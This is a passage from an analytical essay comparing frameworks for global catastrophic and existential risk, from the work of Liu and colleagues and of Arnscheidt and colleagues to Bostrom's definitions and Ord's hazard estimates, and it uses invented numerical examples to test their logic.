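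The legal parallel fits this case well because identifiable officials chose the posture and could change it, but it fits the others less well. Courts generally hold people responsible for an omission only if they had a duty to act, and no treaty obliges a state to defend the Earth from asteroids. Negligence requires someone to have been careless, but a farmer who plants the same high-yielding wheat as the neighbours is acting sensibly, and the danger comes from millions of such decisions. Liu and colleagues themselves attribute monocultures to competition and globalisation.

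The parallel is more useful for choosing a remedy than for assigning blame. Fixing an omission means starting to do something, while fixing negligence means doing the same thing more carefully. An intentional weakness is harder to remove, because its owner will want another way to achieve its purpose. A state that gave up launch-on-warning, for example, might want submarines that could survive a first strike.

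Liu and colleagues admit that the line between passive and active institutional vulnerability is thin. They class a failure to coordinate against a known risk, such as climate change, as active. They class an unwillingness to find out about risks as passive, along with a government's failure to fund research into unidentified dangers. The distinction depends partly on what an institution knew, which outsiders may find hard to establish.

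### Choosing to be exposed

Exposure comes in the same four types, depending on how directly people bring it about. Living on a planet with supervolcanoes is an ontological exposure. Climate change is an indirect exposure because it is a side effect of things people do for other reasons. Clearing forests for farmland is a direct exposure. Keeping nuclear and infectious biological weapons for deterrence is an intentional exposure, as is a government's decision to keep a deterrent large enough to risk a nuclear winter when a smaller one might be enough. Liu and colleagues also separate the exposure of human society from that of the natural environment on which it relies.

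New Orleans illustrates why people accept exposure. The city lies between the Gulf of Mexico and Lake Pontchartrain, on the banks of the Mississippi. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, some people argued for abandoning the city permanently. The US government instead spent billions on rebuilding and gave residents incentives to return, knowing the city would remain unsafe even with better defences. Liu and colleagues do not criticise the residents, and they mention people in Tehran, Kathmandu and San Francisco who also stay in dangerous places for reasons of culture, history or work. They think governments make similar choices at every level, and that survival is often not the main consideration.

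The categories overlap a good deal. Nuclear weapons contribute to both the intentional vulnerabilities and the intentional exposures, and most researchers would call nuclear war a hazard. The internet and global energy markets could be vulnerabilities, but Liu and colleagues suggest classifying such shared infrastructure as exposure because it creates new places where hazards and weaknesses meet. The overlap does little harm if the lists are only meant to prompt ideas, but anyone who put numbers into the formula could easily count the same problem twice.

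### Symbolic safety and harmful cures

Liu and colleagues think that defeating pandemics or preventing nuclear war would be a hollow achievement if social strife or the collapse of ecosystems ruined humanity a few decades later. They worry that success against a few famous hazards could produce only "symbolic" safety, in which people believe the danger has passed although their societies are as fragile as before, or more so. Politicians may prefer a simple technical measure, such as more vaccine manufacturing capacity, because it lets them claim to have acted without making harder or more expensive changes. Liu and colleagues call this a moral hazard, an economist's term for the way protection can encourage carelessness.

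This is plausible, and flood defence offers a familiar local example. A levee keeps out ordinary floods, people build more houses behind it, and the rare flood that overtops it then does more damage. But Liu and colleagues give no case in which work on a global hazard made a society more fragile in this way. Extra vaccine factories would not obviously lead anyone to let grain stocks run down, and a government that dropped its vaccine programme might spend the money on something unrelated to catastrophes. "Hollow" also seems too strong, since the people the vaccines saved would still have benefited even if a different disaster came later.

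Liu and colleagues acknowledge that policies to reduce vulnerability can backfire. They use the medical term *iatrogenesis*, harm caused by the healer, for the possibility that trying to cure one weakness creates another. Their list of built vulnerabilities includes a future programme to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, because interrupting it could cause a termination shock. Such a programme would reduce one danger but make the climate dependent on continuous maintenance.

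In *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Futerman (2022) complicated this example with his research on what would happen if a nuclear war stopped the spraying. Smoke from the burning cities would cool the planet while the termination shock warmed it, and in his early work the spraying programme seemed, if anything, to slightly moderate the war's effects on the climate. Two connected dangers are therefore not always worse than the same two dangers separately, so researchers have to study each combination individually.

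Liu and colleagues conclude that governments should reduce vulnerability now and not wait until after a disaster to adapt. They also hope that ordinary improvements in government could make humanity more resilient to the worst outcomes, just as ordinary failures could contribute to them. This is speculative, but some of the measures would be worth taking even if it is wrong. Larger grain stocks would help in a regional famine even if no regional famine could threaten civilisation. These ordinary benefits are enough to justify the stocks, but they do not show that money set aside for preventing extinction should pay for them.

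### What the multiplication sign means

The paper gives no units for the three factors, so it isn't clear what multiplying them means. Liu and colleagues say in a footnote that their formula expresses a relation between variables and is not a mathematically valid equation. The notation is standard in the field they took it from, and PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk*, a United Nations reference page, uses the same formula.

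The simplest interpretation is that the multiplication sign means "and". *Risk, Hazard and Vulnerability*, a teaching page on natural hazards, interprets a two-factor version this way. It takes that version from the disaster researchers Wisner, Blaikie, Cannon and Davis and calls it a "pseudo-equation". Each factor is one if it is high and zero if it is low, so the risk is high only when both are high. This fits much of Liu and colleagues' argument, but it cannot show whether one risk is larger than another.

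A second interpretation treats the factors as quantities. In *Formal Matters on the Topic of Risk Mitigation* (2022), an essay from the volcano observatory at Mount Etna, the hazard is the probability of the event, the exposure is the value of what lies in its path, and the vulnerability is the fraction of that value the event would destroy. Suppose a village worth £50 million has a 1 in 100 chance of flooding each year, and a flood would destroy a fifth of its value. Multiplying the three gives an expected loss of £100,000 a year. The essay describes the usual formula as "essentially qualitative" and makes it exact by calculating the product at each point on a map and adding up the results.

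Even then, the factors are not independent. A rampart may make one building less vulnerable to lava but divert the flow towards another, which changes the hazard there. So in the essay, hazard, exposure and vulnerability are functions that share some inputs, rather than three separate numbers.

Expected loss is also an awkward measure of existential risk. A 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of losing all 8 billion people gives an expected loss of 80,000 lives a year, and so does a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of losing 1% of them. The second disaster would be appalling, but humanity would survive it, and people who study existential risk care about that difference.

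It is therefore better to treat the formula as a chain of probabilities. The first is the chance that a shock occurs, the second is the chance that it reaches a weak point if it occurs, and the third is the chance of collapse if it reaches one. Multiplying them is valid however closely the factors are related, provided each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying separately estimated averages can give badly wrong results.

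American officials ran into this problem with a similar formula. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticised its use in deciding which US infrastructure to protect from terrorists. He objected that the formula ignores correlations between its factors, that the resulting risks cannot simply be added up, and that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous. Barry Ezell, who defended the formula, complained that toy examples do not prove that an alternative would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, and that the correlations can reverse the formula's rankings.

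An invented example about food shows how multiplying average probabilities can rank two countries' risks in the wrong order. In the first country, half of all years are bad. A bad year brings a 20% chance of a shock and also empties the grain stores, so any shock causes a collapse. Good years bring no shocks, and the stores are full enough to prevent a collapse. The average yearly chance of a shock is 10%, and the average chance that the system would fail in one is 50%, which multiply to 5%. The true yearly chance of collapse is 10%, because it is 20% in half the years and zero in the rest. In the second country, every year has a 10% chance of a shock, which would cause a collapse 70% of the time. Its yearly chance of collapse is therefore 7%, which is higher than the first country's 5% estimate but lower than its true 10%.

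Such correlations are likely in the cases that interest Liu and colleagues. One failed harvest can use up food reserves and start unrest that makes the next failure worse, and a terrorist with an engineered crop disease would presumably target the most widely planted variety. Liu and colleagues avoid Cox's objections by putting no numbers into their formula, but without numbers it cannot support any claim about which risks are larger.

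### A comparison with invented numbers

In this invented example, minor shocks strike once in ten years. The giant hazard in the last row has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring each year and, if it occurs, a 50% chance of leading to global collapse. The two rows for minor shocks differ only in the chance that a single shock leads to global collapse.

| | Yearly chance of the event | Chance that it ends in global collapse | Yearly chance of collapse |
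|---|---|---|---|
| Minor shocks in a fragile world | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Minor shocks in a sturdy world | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Giant hazard | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 million |

Minor shocks are 20 times as likely as the giant hazard to cause a collapse in the fragile world, but 50 times less likely in the sturdy one. The two routes are equally dangerous if each minor shock has a 1 in 200,000 chance of ending in collapse. Nobody has measured this probability, and measuring it would be very hard. If the relevant world economy is about 80 years old, it has been through roughly eight such shocks. Even if each had carried a 1 in 4 chance of global collapse, there would have been a 10% chance of surviving all eight. This record is too short to show whether the probability is closer to 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million.

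How symbolic it would be to abolish the giant hazard also depends on how fragile the world is. Abolishing it would reduce the total risk by about 5% in the fragile world and by about 98% in the sturdy one. Liu and colleagues are therefore right that removing a famous hazard might achieve little, but only if the world is fragile, which is the point in dispute.

The comparison also depends on how rare the giant hazard is. A yearly chance of one in a million might be right for a large asteroid, but many researchers think the worst man-made dangers are far more likely. If the yearly chance were 1 in 10,000, and half of such events ended in collapse, the yearly chance of collapse from the giant hazard would be 1 in 20,000, five times the risk from minor shocks even in the fragile world. All these figures concern collapse, which is an existential outcome only if the survivors never recover.

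### Does the argument prove too much?

The most pointed public criticism concerns the general approach and doesn't name the 2018 paper. It came in replies to the text of Futerman's talk, which he had posted online. He had argued that the dominant "simple" way of studying existential risk equates it with existential hazards and neglects vulnerability, exposure and government responses. He wanted researchers to use both approaches.

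Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, agreed that both approaches were useful but defended simple models. He prefers to start with the simplest model and add complexity only when it corrects a glaring fault. He pointed out that a more complex model is nearly always more accurate but can be less usable and harder for others to check. He was happy to wait for supporters of complex models to produce important results.

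Another participant cited research by Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson on how island nations would cope with global disasters. New Zealand grows plenty of food but distributes it by road, and it had closed its only oil refinery. A list of hazards would probably have missed that weakness, because it matters after any disaster that cuts off imported fuel. The example supports the claim that studying vulnerability can produce specific, practical advice, but it does not show that such weaknesses are a large part of existential risk.

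John Halstead, who had written a long report on climate change and existential risk, objected to the argument from cascades. If climate change could add between 0.01 and 1 percentage points to existential risk by setting off failures elsewhere, he argued, then so could many other problems that do comparable economic harm. His list of eleven includes mispriced water, restrictions on immigration, bad monetary policy and housing regulation. He thought this reasoning would make doom almost certain and make it hard to explain how civilisation had reached its present level of technology. He also asked why weather disasters had not caused a global cascade in 1980, when the world was poorer, or in the 1920s, when many more people died in them.

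Halstead's arithmetic doesn't quite lead to near-certain doom, which would need roughly 300 independent problems at the top of his range. Eleven problems at 1 percentage point each would add about 11 points, and at 0.01 points each about a tenth of a point. But 11 points is still much more than most researchers in the field would accept for such problems. Anyone who takes boring apocalypses seriously therefore has to explain why some weaknesses could bring down the world and most could not. The four types of vulnerability don't help with that, because they sort weaknesses by origin and not by how much damage they could do.

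Futerman accepted that the other problems could contribute to systemic risk. He answered the question about past disasters by saying that if the chance of such a cascade were only 5% a century, we shouldn't expect to have seen one, because the highly globalised economy had hardly existed that long. His reply is sound, since at that rate there would be about a 96% chance of going 80 years without a cascade. But it relies on the world having become more fragile in some respects as it became more connected, whereas Halstead points to the steep fall in deaths from weather disasters as evidence of growing resilience. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, suggests that both could be true because a certain type of complexity may lead to fragility and become a source of catastrophic or even existential risk. A society could then get better at handling familiar storms while becoming more likely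 to fail in some unfamiliar way.

When Halstead asked for numbers, Futerman put total existential risk between 0.01% and 10%, and said he had little confidence in most methods of estimating it. The top of that range is a thousand times the bottom, the same ratio as between the chances of collapse per shock in the fragile and sturdy worlds above.

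## The later systemic account: amplification and latent risk

Answering Halstead's objection requires explaining how small damage grows into large damage, and neither of the 2018 papers explains this in much detail. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) try to do so in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*.

Their article appeared in *Global Sustainability*. Nine of its twelve authors work at CSER, including Kemp, Mani, Sundaram and the lead author, Constantin Arnscheidt. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also co-wrote the paper on critical systems, is now at another Cambridge centre. Nico Wunderling studies the climate in Frankfurt and Potsdam. Anders Sandberg works at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm but spent many years at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, so the city labels are only approximate here too.

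The article joins two bodies of research that had developed mostly apart. Researchers of global catastrophic risk study how bad things could get, usually starting from a hazard, while researchers of systemic risk study how trouble spreads through connected banks, harvests or power grids, typically with smaller disasters in mind. Arnscheidt and colleagues apply ideas from systemic risk research to the worst cases studied in global catastrophic risk. They write of extinction risk and collapse risk rather than "existential risk", because using that term means judging how bad other outcomes are compared with extinction.

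### A ball in a valley

They use "global system" to mean the worldwide web of economic, social, political and cultural relations, including the people in it and the materials they extract and trade. Nearly every global catastrophe would reach humanity through this system. The exceptions are events such as a vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would destroy everything regardless of what people had built. However, the state of the system doesn't always make much difference to the harm. Much of the death toll from a ten-kilometre asteroid would come from failed harvests, and well-run grain markets would save only some of the victims.

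The later account treats the global system as a *complex adaptive system*, meaning that its large-scale behaviour arises from many local interactions and from selection among the parts. The world price of wheat, for example, emerges from the choices of millions of farmers and buyers, who then adjust to it. A jet engine is complicated but not complex in this sense, because an engineer who understands the parts can predict what the whole will do.

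Feedbacks explain much of how such systems behave. A stabilising feedback dampens a change. For example, when wheat becomes expensive, farmers plant more of it and the price falls. A destabilising feedback amplifies a change. If governments react to expensive wheat by banning exports, wheat becomes more expensive elsewhere, and more governments ban exports.

Arnscheidt and colleagues picture the state of the world as a ball in a valley. Small shocks push the ball up the slope and it rolls back, because stabilising feedbacks dominate there. A large enough shock pushes it over the ridge. Destabilising feedbacks then take over, and the ball rolls into another valley, which may represent a global catastrophe. The same shock does more harm in a shallow valley than in a deep one.

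They call this picture vastly oversimplified. The real world can change in far more than one direction, and there are many possible catastrophes and routes to them. The picture shows how a world could look stable until shortly before it failed, but it has no scale, and nobody knows how high the ridge is.

### Hazards from inside the system

Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that many of the most worrying hazards come from inside the global system, including climate change, nuclear weapons, some biological threats and advanced AI. Other hazards, like asteroids, come from outside it.

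They give two explanations for why people keep creating such dangers. One is that a few powerful organisations create most of them. Seventy-eight fossil-fuel producers account for more than 70% of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, nine states have nuclear weapons, and a handful of companies lead the development of AI. The other explanation is that these organisations respond to incentives that would tempt almost anyone in their place. Companies sell oil because it is very profitable, and governments justify their arsenals as rational strategy. In a complex adaptive system, selection acts on the parts, so behaviour that helps a company or state succeed can spread even if it endangers everyone.

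The explanations imply different remedies. If the nine nuclear-armed governments are the problem, a treaty among them might solve it, but if the problem is rivalry between states, a tenth may build a bomb. The first explanation also fits a list organised by hazard, which makes it easy to see who is responsible for each one. Showing that a hazard arises inside the system is therefore not, by itself, an argument against tackling it directly.

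### Vulnerability is a property, amplification a process

Vulnerability is a property of a system, much as it is for Liu and colleagues. *Amplification* is the process by which a hazard, once it has occurred, causes a catastrophe much larger than its direct impact. A dry forest is vulnerable all summer, even if no fire starts. Amplification occurs when a match sets one tree alight and the fire spreads from tree to tree.

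The distinction matters in practice because a government can inspect vulnerability in advance, for example by counting grain stocks or wheat-exporting countries, but can only observe amplification as it happens or estimate it with a model. The two overlap, though, since Arnscheidt and colleagues count a greater potential for amplification as a form of greater vulnerability.

In the valley picture, a system may be vulnerable because its valley is shallow, so that a modest shock can push it over the ridge, because the feedbacks beyond the ridge are strong, or because the valley on the other side is a terrible place to end up. These weaknesses call for different measures. Larger grain stocks would deepen the first valley, an agreement against export bans would weaken the feedbacks, and seed banks or printed engineering manuals might make the worst outcome less bad.

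Amplification can occur without a ridge. Two hazards that strike together may do more damage than they would separately, and one may set off the other. Arnscheidt and colleagues expect the worst harm from climate change to come through conflict, famine and displacement, and they think AI could contribute to catastrophe by destabilising societies before it reaches general human ability. Their past examples of amplification, such as the blocking of the Suez Canal in 2021, are much smaller in scale.

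They drop exposure as a separate factor. The network of airline routes that turns a local outbreak into a pandemic could count as a vulnerability or a source of exposure, and they include it under vulnerability. This removes one of the overlaps in Liu and colleagues' scheme, where shared infrastructure could go under either heading.

### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

Arnscheidt and colleagues think that the world's vulnerability to global catastrophe has probably been rising, and they give three reasons: growing interconnection, declining diversity and dependence on complex technology.

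There is strong evidence that the world has become more interconnected. The number of air passengers doubled from 2 billion in 2000 to 4 billion in 2019, and trade in food has also grown a great deal. Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Global polycrisis*, an article on how the world's crises affect one another, add that air freight grew sixfold between 1980 and 2020, and that the value of goods trade grew twelvefold between 1980 and 2022. The trade figure is in current prices, and US consumer prices rose about three and a half times over the same years, so a good part of the increase is inflation. Their count of air passengers is only 1.8 billion because it ends in 2020, when the pandemic had sharply reduced air travel. That drop shows that people can cut some connections quickly when they become dangerous, although in this case the virus had already spread.

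These figures measure connection, and a further argument is needed to link connection to fragility. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment from Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam in which 100 ladders leaning against a wall are tied together. Each ladder becomes much less likely to fall, but if one falls they all do.

Suppose each of the 100 loose ladders has a 1 in 100 chance of falling on any day. On average one falls every day, and the chance that all 100 fall together is practically zero. Now suppose the ladders are tied together and have a 1 in 10,000 chance of all falling on any day. The average loss drops to a hundredth of what it was, but all 100 now fall together about once in 27 years. Someone who watched the tied ladders for a year would have a 96% chance of seeing none fall. The decline in disaster deaths that Halstead cited would fit such a world as well as one that had simply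 become safer.

Unlike the ladders, the world economy has links that vary in strength, and some break under strain before they can pull anything else down. A country that loses one supplier can often find another. Arnscheidt and colleagues accept that interconnection protects against smaller shocks by letting supplies flow to places that run short. Whether it also makes large failures more likely depends on the arrangement of the links, which the volume of trade does not show.

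The loss of diversity makes it harder to adapt when conditions change. A few staple grains, companies and countries dominate food production. This concentration raises output in ordinary years but leaves fewer alternatives if one of those grains or suppliers fails. Ecologists use a related concept, *response diversity*, for the way different parts of a system react differently to the same shock, so that some keep working. Lawrence and colleagues argue that connection and uniformity reinforce each other, because global markets favour standard products and standard products make it easier to connect markets.

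Dependence on technology mainly affects how bad a failure would be. Machinery, fertiliser and high-yielding crops greatly increased harvests during the twentieth century, and most people now rely on them for food. Arnscheidt and colleagues, drawing on Manheim, add that this dependence is often hard to reverse, because people lose the equipment and knowledge that older methods required. A farmer who has always used a tractor may be unable to go back to oxen, because there may be none available and nobody who can train them.

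They explain all three trends partly by the rewards for efficiency. A company that keeps small stocks makes more money in normal years, and it does not pay the full cost if the whole supply chain fails. Other causes do not involve bad incentives. New airline routes tend to go to airports that already have many, so hubs grow without anyone planning them, and a failure at a hub affects a large part of the network.

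The article claims only that there are "signs" that overall vulnerability has been increasing. It is a review with no new data, and it doesn't combine the three trends into a measure or weigh them against changes in the other direction, such as better vaccines and more wealth to spend on recovery. It is easy to accept that a worldwide failure of industrial farming would kill more people now than in 1900, but much less clear that such a failure has become more likely. Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape write more flatly in *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a 2026 risk report from the Global Challenges Foundation, that global risks "are becoming increasingly interconnected" and that they accelerate one another.

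### Latent risk

*Latent risk* is risk that present actions create but that becomes active only under different conditions. The standard example is the termination shock. Spraying particles to cool the planet creates this risk, which stays dormant as long as the spraying continues.

Arnscheidt and colleagues are most interested in the latent risks that a global collapse would activate. Industrial societies have already burned most of the fossil fuel that was easy to reach, so survivors might find it harder to industrialise again. Scattered groups might also become too small to cooperate or to keep their numbers up. A catastrophe that left the Earth habitable could therefore still end in extinction. The authors call this reasoning speculative and mention, as a counterpoint, that survivors could take metals from ruined cities far more easily than their ancestors mined them.

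A hypothetical example shows why such risks are easy to overlook. Suppose the chance of a global collapse this century is 1 in 100, and the chance that survivors would never recover is 1 in 10. The chance of a permanent collapse is then 1 in 1,000. If using up the remaining accessible coal raises the chance of no recovery to 1 in 5, the chance of a permanent collapse doubles to 1 in 500. No hazard has become more likely and the world is no more vulnerable to collapse, so an assessment of the chance of collapse alone would not show the increase.

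The authors concede that one could describe all this as hazards and vulnerabilities changing over time. The separate name is a useful reminder to look at future conditions, but it does not identify a new kind of cause.

### Synchronous failure and polycrisis

The later systemic account takes much of its framework from two earlier accounts of connected crises. *Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015) starts from trends that closely resemble those on the Cambridge list: the growing scale of human activity, increasing connection and declining diversity. Its eleven authors include Johan Rockström and Will Steffen, whose work on planetary boundaries also shaped the Cambridge list of critical systems.

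*Synchronous failure* describes three patterns by which these trends produce crises. In a "long fuse big bang", pressure builds slowly with little visible effect, then causes an abrupt change. "Simultaneous stresses" together cause a crisis that none would cause alone. In a "ramifying cascade", a failure spreads along many branches through connected systems. The paper's case studies are the financial, energy and food shocks of 2008 and 2009. Kemp and the archaeologist Eric Cline later applied the same patterns to the collapse of Bronze Age states around the eastern Mediterranean.

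The word *polycrisis* existed earlier but became fashionable after the World Economic Forum's meeting in January 2023. Some critics dismissed it as a buzzword that obscured the role of capitalism, and others pointed out that crises have always overlapped. Lawrence and colleagues tried to make the term precise by defining a global polycrisis as crises in several global systems that are causally entangled and together do serious harm to humanity's prospects.

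Their model separates slow *stresses* from fast *triggers*. Before 2008, the stresses included widespread trade in opaque securities based on overvalued housing, and banks whose balance sheets had become closely linked. The collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers was the trigger. The stresses made the valley shallower, and the trigger pushed the ball out. Crises can connect in several ways. Two systems may share a stress, as when an ageing population strains both hospitals and public finances. One crisis may set off another, or two may keep making each other worse.

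Lawrence and colleagues think that a worsening polycrisis is already under way and that crises appear to be synchronising. The second claim is hard to establish. They divide the world into eight global systems. If each were in crisis one year in five, independently of the others, three or more would be in crisis at once in about a fifth of all years. Simultaneous crises in several systems are therefore weak evidence that one is causing another, unless someone can trace the mechanism. Lawrence and colleagues want research to do this, and write that the current crises are certainly connected, "although exactly how remains unclear". In Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A new landscape of global crises* (2015), Carl Folke, a co-author of *Synchronous failure*, had asked for more research on the links between energy, food, water, climate and finance.

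A polycrisis consists of harm that is actually happening, so by this definition the Cuban Missile Crisis was only an acute risk of a crisis, because the nuclear war never came. A polycrisis also doesn't have to kill anywhere near 10% of humanity, and Lawrence and colleagues count the oil shocks of the 1970s as an example. Arnscheidt and colleagues instead prefer to keep the language of risk, since without it there is no clear way to discuss disasters that have never occurred. Arnscheidt and Wunderling also co-wrote *Global systemic risk* with Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues. The report begins with the complaint that researchers usually study AI, biotechnology, climate change and nuclear war separately.

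### Acting on a system nobody fully understands

Arnscheidt and colleagues doubt that anyone can know the full state of the global system. They treat global catastrophic risk as a case of "deep uncertainty", in which experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities. They also suggest speaking of global catastrophic *risk*, in the singular, to which each danger contributes. If dangers interact, separate estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and climate change will not add up to the total. This resembles Cox's objection to the American terrorism formula.

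They recommend structured ways of collecting expert judgement to assess risk. Their policy proposals are flexible institutions, backups for vital infrastructure, networks divided into sections so that failures stay contained, and central government offices responsible for the overall risk. They acknowledge a tension in these proposals, since they criticise top-down planning as unsuited to complex systems and warn that any body set up to manage the complexity becomes part of it and could make things worse.

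They also hope to find *leverage points*, places where a small intervention has a large effect. Because these systems are non-linear, a small reform might do great good, just as a small shock can do great damage. But finding leverage points in advance requires the kind of knowledge they say is out of reach, and they note that early warning signs of tipping points have so far worked better in hindsight than in prediction. Their one example from catastrophic risk is control over access to the computing power used for AI. That measure acts directly on the source of a hazard, and a researcher could propose it without knowing anything about complex adaptive systems.

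Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge limits to their approach. Treating the world as one system hides the fact that some countries and companies create far more risk than others, and talk of systems can obscure the choices of particular people. Their framework also still begins with a hazard that occurs with some probability, so it does not handle slow dangers that feed into one another well. Liu and colleagues cared most about those dangers, and Arnscheidt and colleagues think the polycrisis model may handle them better.

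### What changes from the 2018 papers

The Cambridge grid has categories for the system that fails and for the means of spread, but none that suits a feedback loop. Export bans that provoke further export bans don't spread the way dust or a virus does, and classifying them as spread through a human network leaves out the feedback that makes them dangerous. The newer framework describes this feedback directly as amplification. However, it no longer treats failures of prevention as a separate part, although it discusses incentives and institutions throughout.

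Liu and colleagues sorted vulnerabilities by whether people had caused them through omission, carelessness or intent. Arnscheidt and colleagues explain why vulnerabilities can accumulate even when everyone behaves sensibly. They also claim that the total is growing, which Liu and colleagues did not try to show.

The label given to the termination shock depends on the classification scheme. Avin and colleagues listed it as a catastrophe scenario, Liu and colleagues as a built vulnerability, and Arnscheidt and colleagues as a latent risk. All three labels are defensible, and they lead to much the same advice, which is not to start a cooling programme that one war or bankruptcy could stop.

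The newer account also offers part of an answer to Halstead. A weakness could threaten the world if it makes a system easier to tip out of its stable state, or if it strengthens a feedback that takes hold after the system tips. Other weaknesses merely cost money. Export bans seem to belong in the first group. Restrictive housing regulation, one of Halstead's examples of a problem that nobody expects to end civilisation, seems to belong in the second, since expensive homes in one city do not usually cause a worldwide breakdown. But overvalued housing was among the stresses behind the 2008 crash, and few people had identified it beforehand as a danger to the whole financial system.

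## The Oxford approach: hazards ranked by their threat to the long-term future

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute based their work on a judgement that Arnscheidt and colleagues chose not to make, about how much worse extinction is than other disasters. The Oxford researchers asked how likely each danger was to end humanity's future. On that test, a catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions of people could matter less than a much less likely one that killed everybody.

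### Bostrom's definition and grid

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as a threat of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential. The definition comes from a grid of six boxes that sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). People can recover from endurable harm, while terminal harm kills or permanently cripples them. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom therefore counted a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as endurable, though extremely horrible, because humanity could eventually recover.

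*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012), published in *Global Policy* in 2013, added two levels of scope to his earlier grid, above the global one: trans-generational, for harm to many generations, and pan-generational, for harm to all or nearly all future generations. Severity now ran from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, and an existential risk had to be both crushing and pan-generational.

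The article also sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. In *human extinction*, humanity dies out before reaching "technological maturity", a state close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. In *permanent stagnation*, people survive but never reach maturity, perhaps because civilisation collapses and nobody rebuilds it. In *flawed realisation*, humanity reaches maturity but irreversibly wastes most of its value, for instance because machines without consciousness replace conscious beings. In *subsequent ruination*, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

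These are classes of outcome, so a single hazard can belong to several. A nuclear war, for example, might cause extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The standard of technological maturity is also contentious. A peaceful and prosperous world whose technology levelled off far below that standard would count as an existential catastrophe, though many people would not call it one.

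### Why extinction would differ in kind

Bostrom's case for treating extinction separately draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though most people think the opposite. With today's population, the 99% war would leave about 80 million survivors, and their descendants over the next billion years might make up nearly all the people who will ever live. A war that killed everyone would prevent those lives.

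Bostrom estimated that extinction could prevent at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives of ordinary length, assuming a billion people could otherwise live sustainably on Earth for a billion years. This is his most cautious estimate because it leaves out settlement in space. On this estimate, reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives in expectation.

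Counting future lives can reverse a ranking of hazards, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a famine has a 1 in 10 chance of killing a fifth of humanity, after which the world recovers, and an engineered virus has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. Counting only people alive now, the expected toll is 160 million for the famine and 8 million for the virus. Adding Bostrom's estimate of future lives raises the virus's expected toll to ten trillion and hardly changes the famine's. Anyone who accepts the premises therefore has good reason to rank dangers by their chance of destroying humanity's long-term future. Bostrom derived a rule of thumb from this called *maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

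The ranking depends on the premises that lives have positive value, that these values add up, and that a life's value does not depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. Bostrom acknowledged that these were simplifications and pointed out that other moral views support the same concern, such as the philosopher Robert Adams's idea that we owe some loyalty to humanity's shared projects. But those views do not obviously make extinction millions of times worse than a disaster that kills a billion people, so they support the ranking less strongly.

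A different objection came from inside Oxford. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argued that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it, because a higher risk means a shorter expected future to protect. In the simplest version of the argument, every century carries the same risk and has the same value. If the risk is 1 in 6, humanity can expect to survive about five more centuries, and removing this century's risk would raise that to six. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would gain about six years, whereas the same cut would gain a century if the risk were 1 in 100.

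Bostrom's enormous numbers therefore hold only if the danger is temporary. Toby Ord hopes it is, and describes a possible state of "existential security" in which humanity has reduced the risk and keeps it low. Nobody has shown that humanity can reach this state, but if it can, surviving this century could secure a very long future.

### Ord's estimates

Ord's *The Precipice* contains the best-known ranking of hazards by their threat to the long-term future. He estimates the chance that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe within about a century of 2020. Aird (2020) collected most of these estimates in a database alongside other people's.

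| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the century |
|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen man-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made dangers, such as dystopia and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
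| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

The entries add up to about 19%, a little more than the total, because Ord rounded them and because humanity can suffer only one catastrophe that ends its prospects. He assumed that people would take the dangers seriously, and thought the total would be about twice as high if they carried on as usual.

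The low figures for nature have the firmest basis. Humans have existed for roughly 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, and Ord explained in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) that they could hardly have survived a 1% risk in each of them. The chance of surviving that long would be about 2 in a billion, compared with about 82% at a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century. Bostrom noted that only a species that survived can look back on its record, so the record may make the past look safer than it was. The argument also works better for extinction than for collapse, since industrial civilisation did not exist for nearly all of that time. Ord did not apply it to naturally arising pandemics, because air travel and modern medicine have changed how diseases spread and how many people they kill.

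Man-made dangers have no such record, and the estimates for them are personal judgements. Ord asked readers not to treat his numbers as objective or precise and wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low. With that margin, the risk from AI would be between 1 in 30 and 3 in 10 and the risk from engineered pandemics between 1 in 90 and 1 in 10, so the order of the two is uncertain. The risk from nuclear war would be at most about 1 in 330, well below both ranges.

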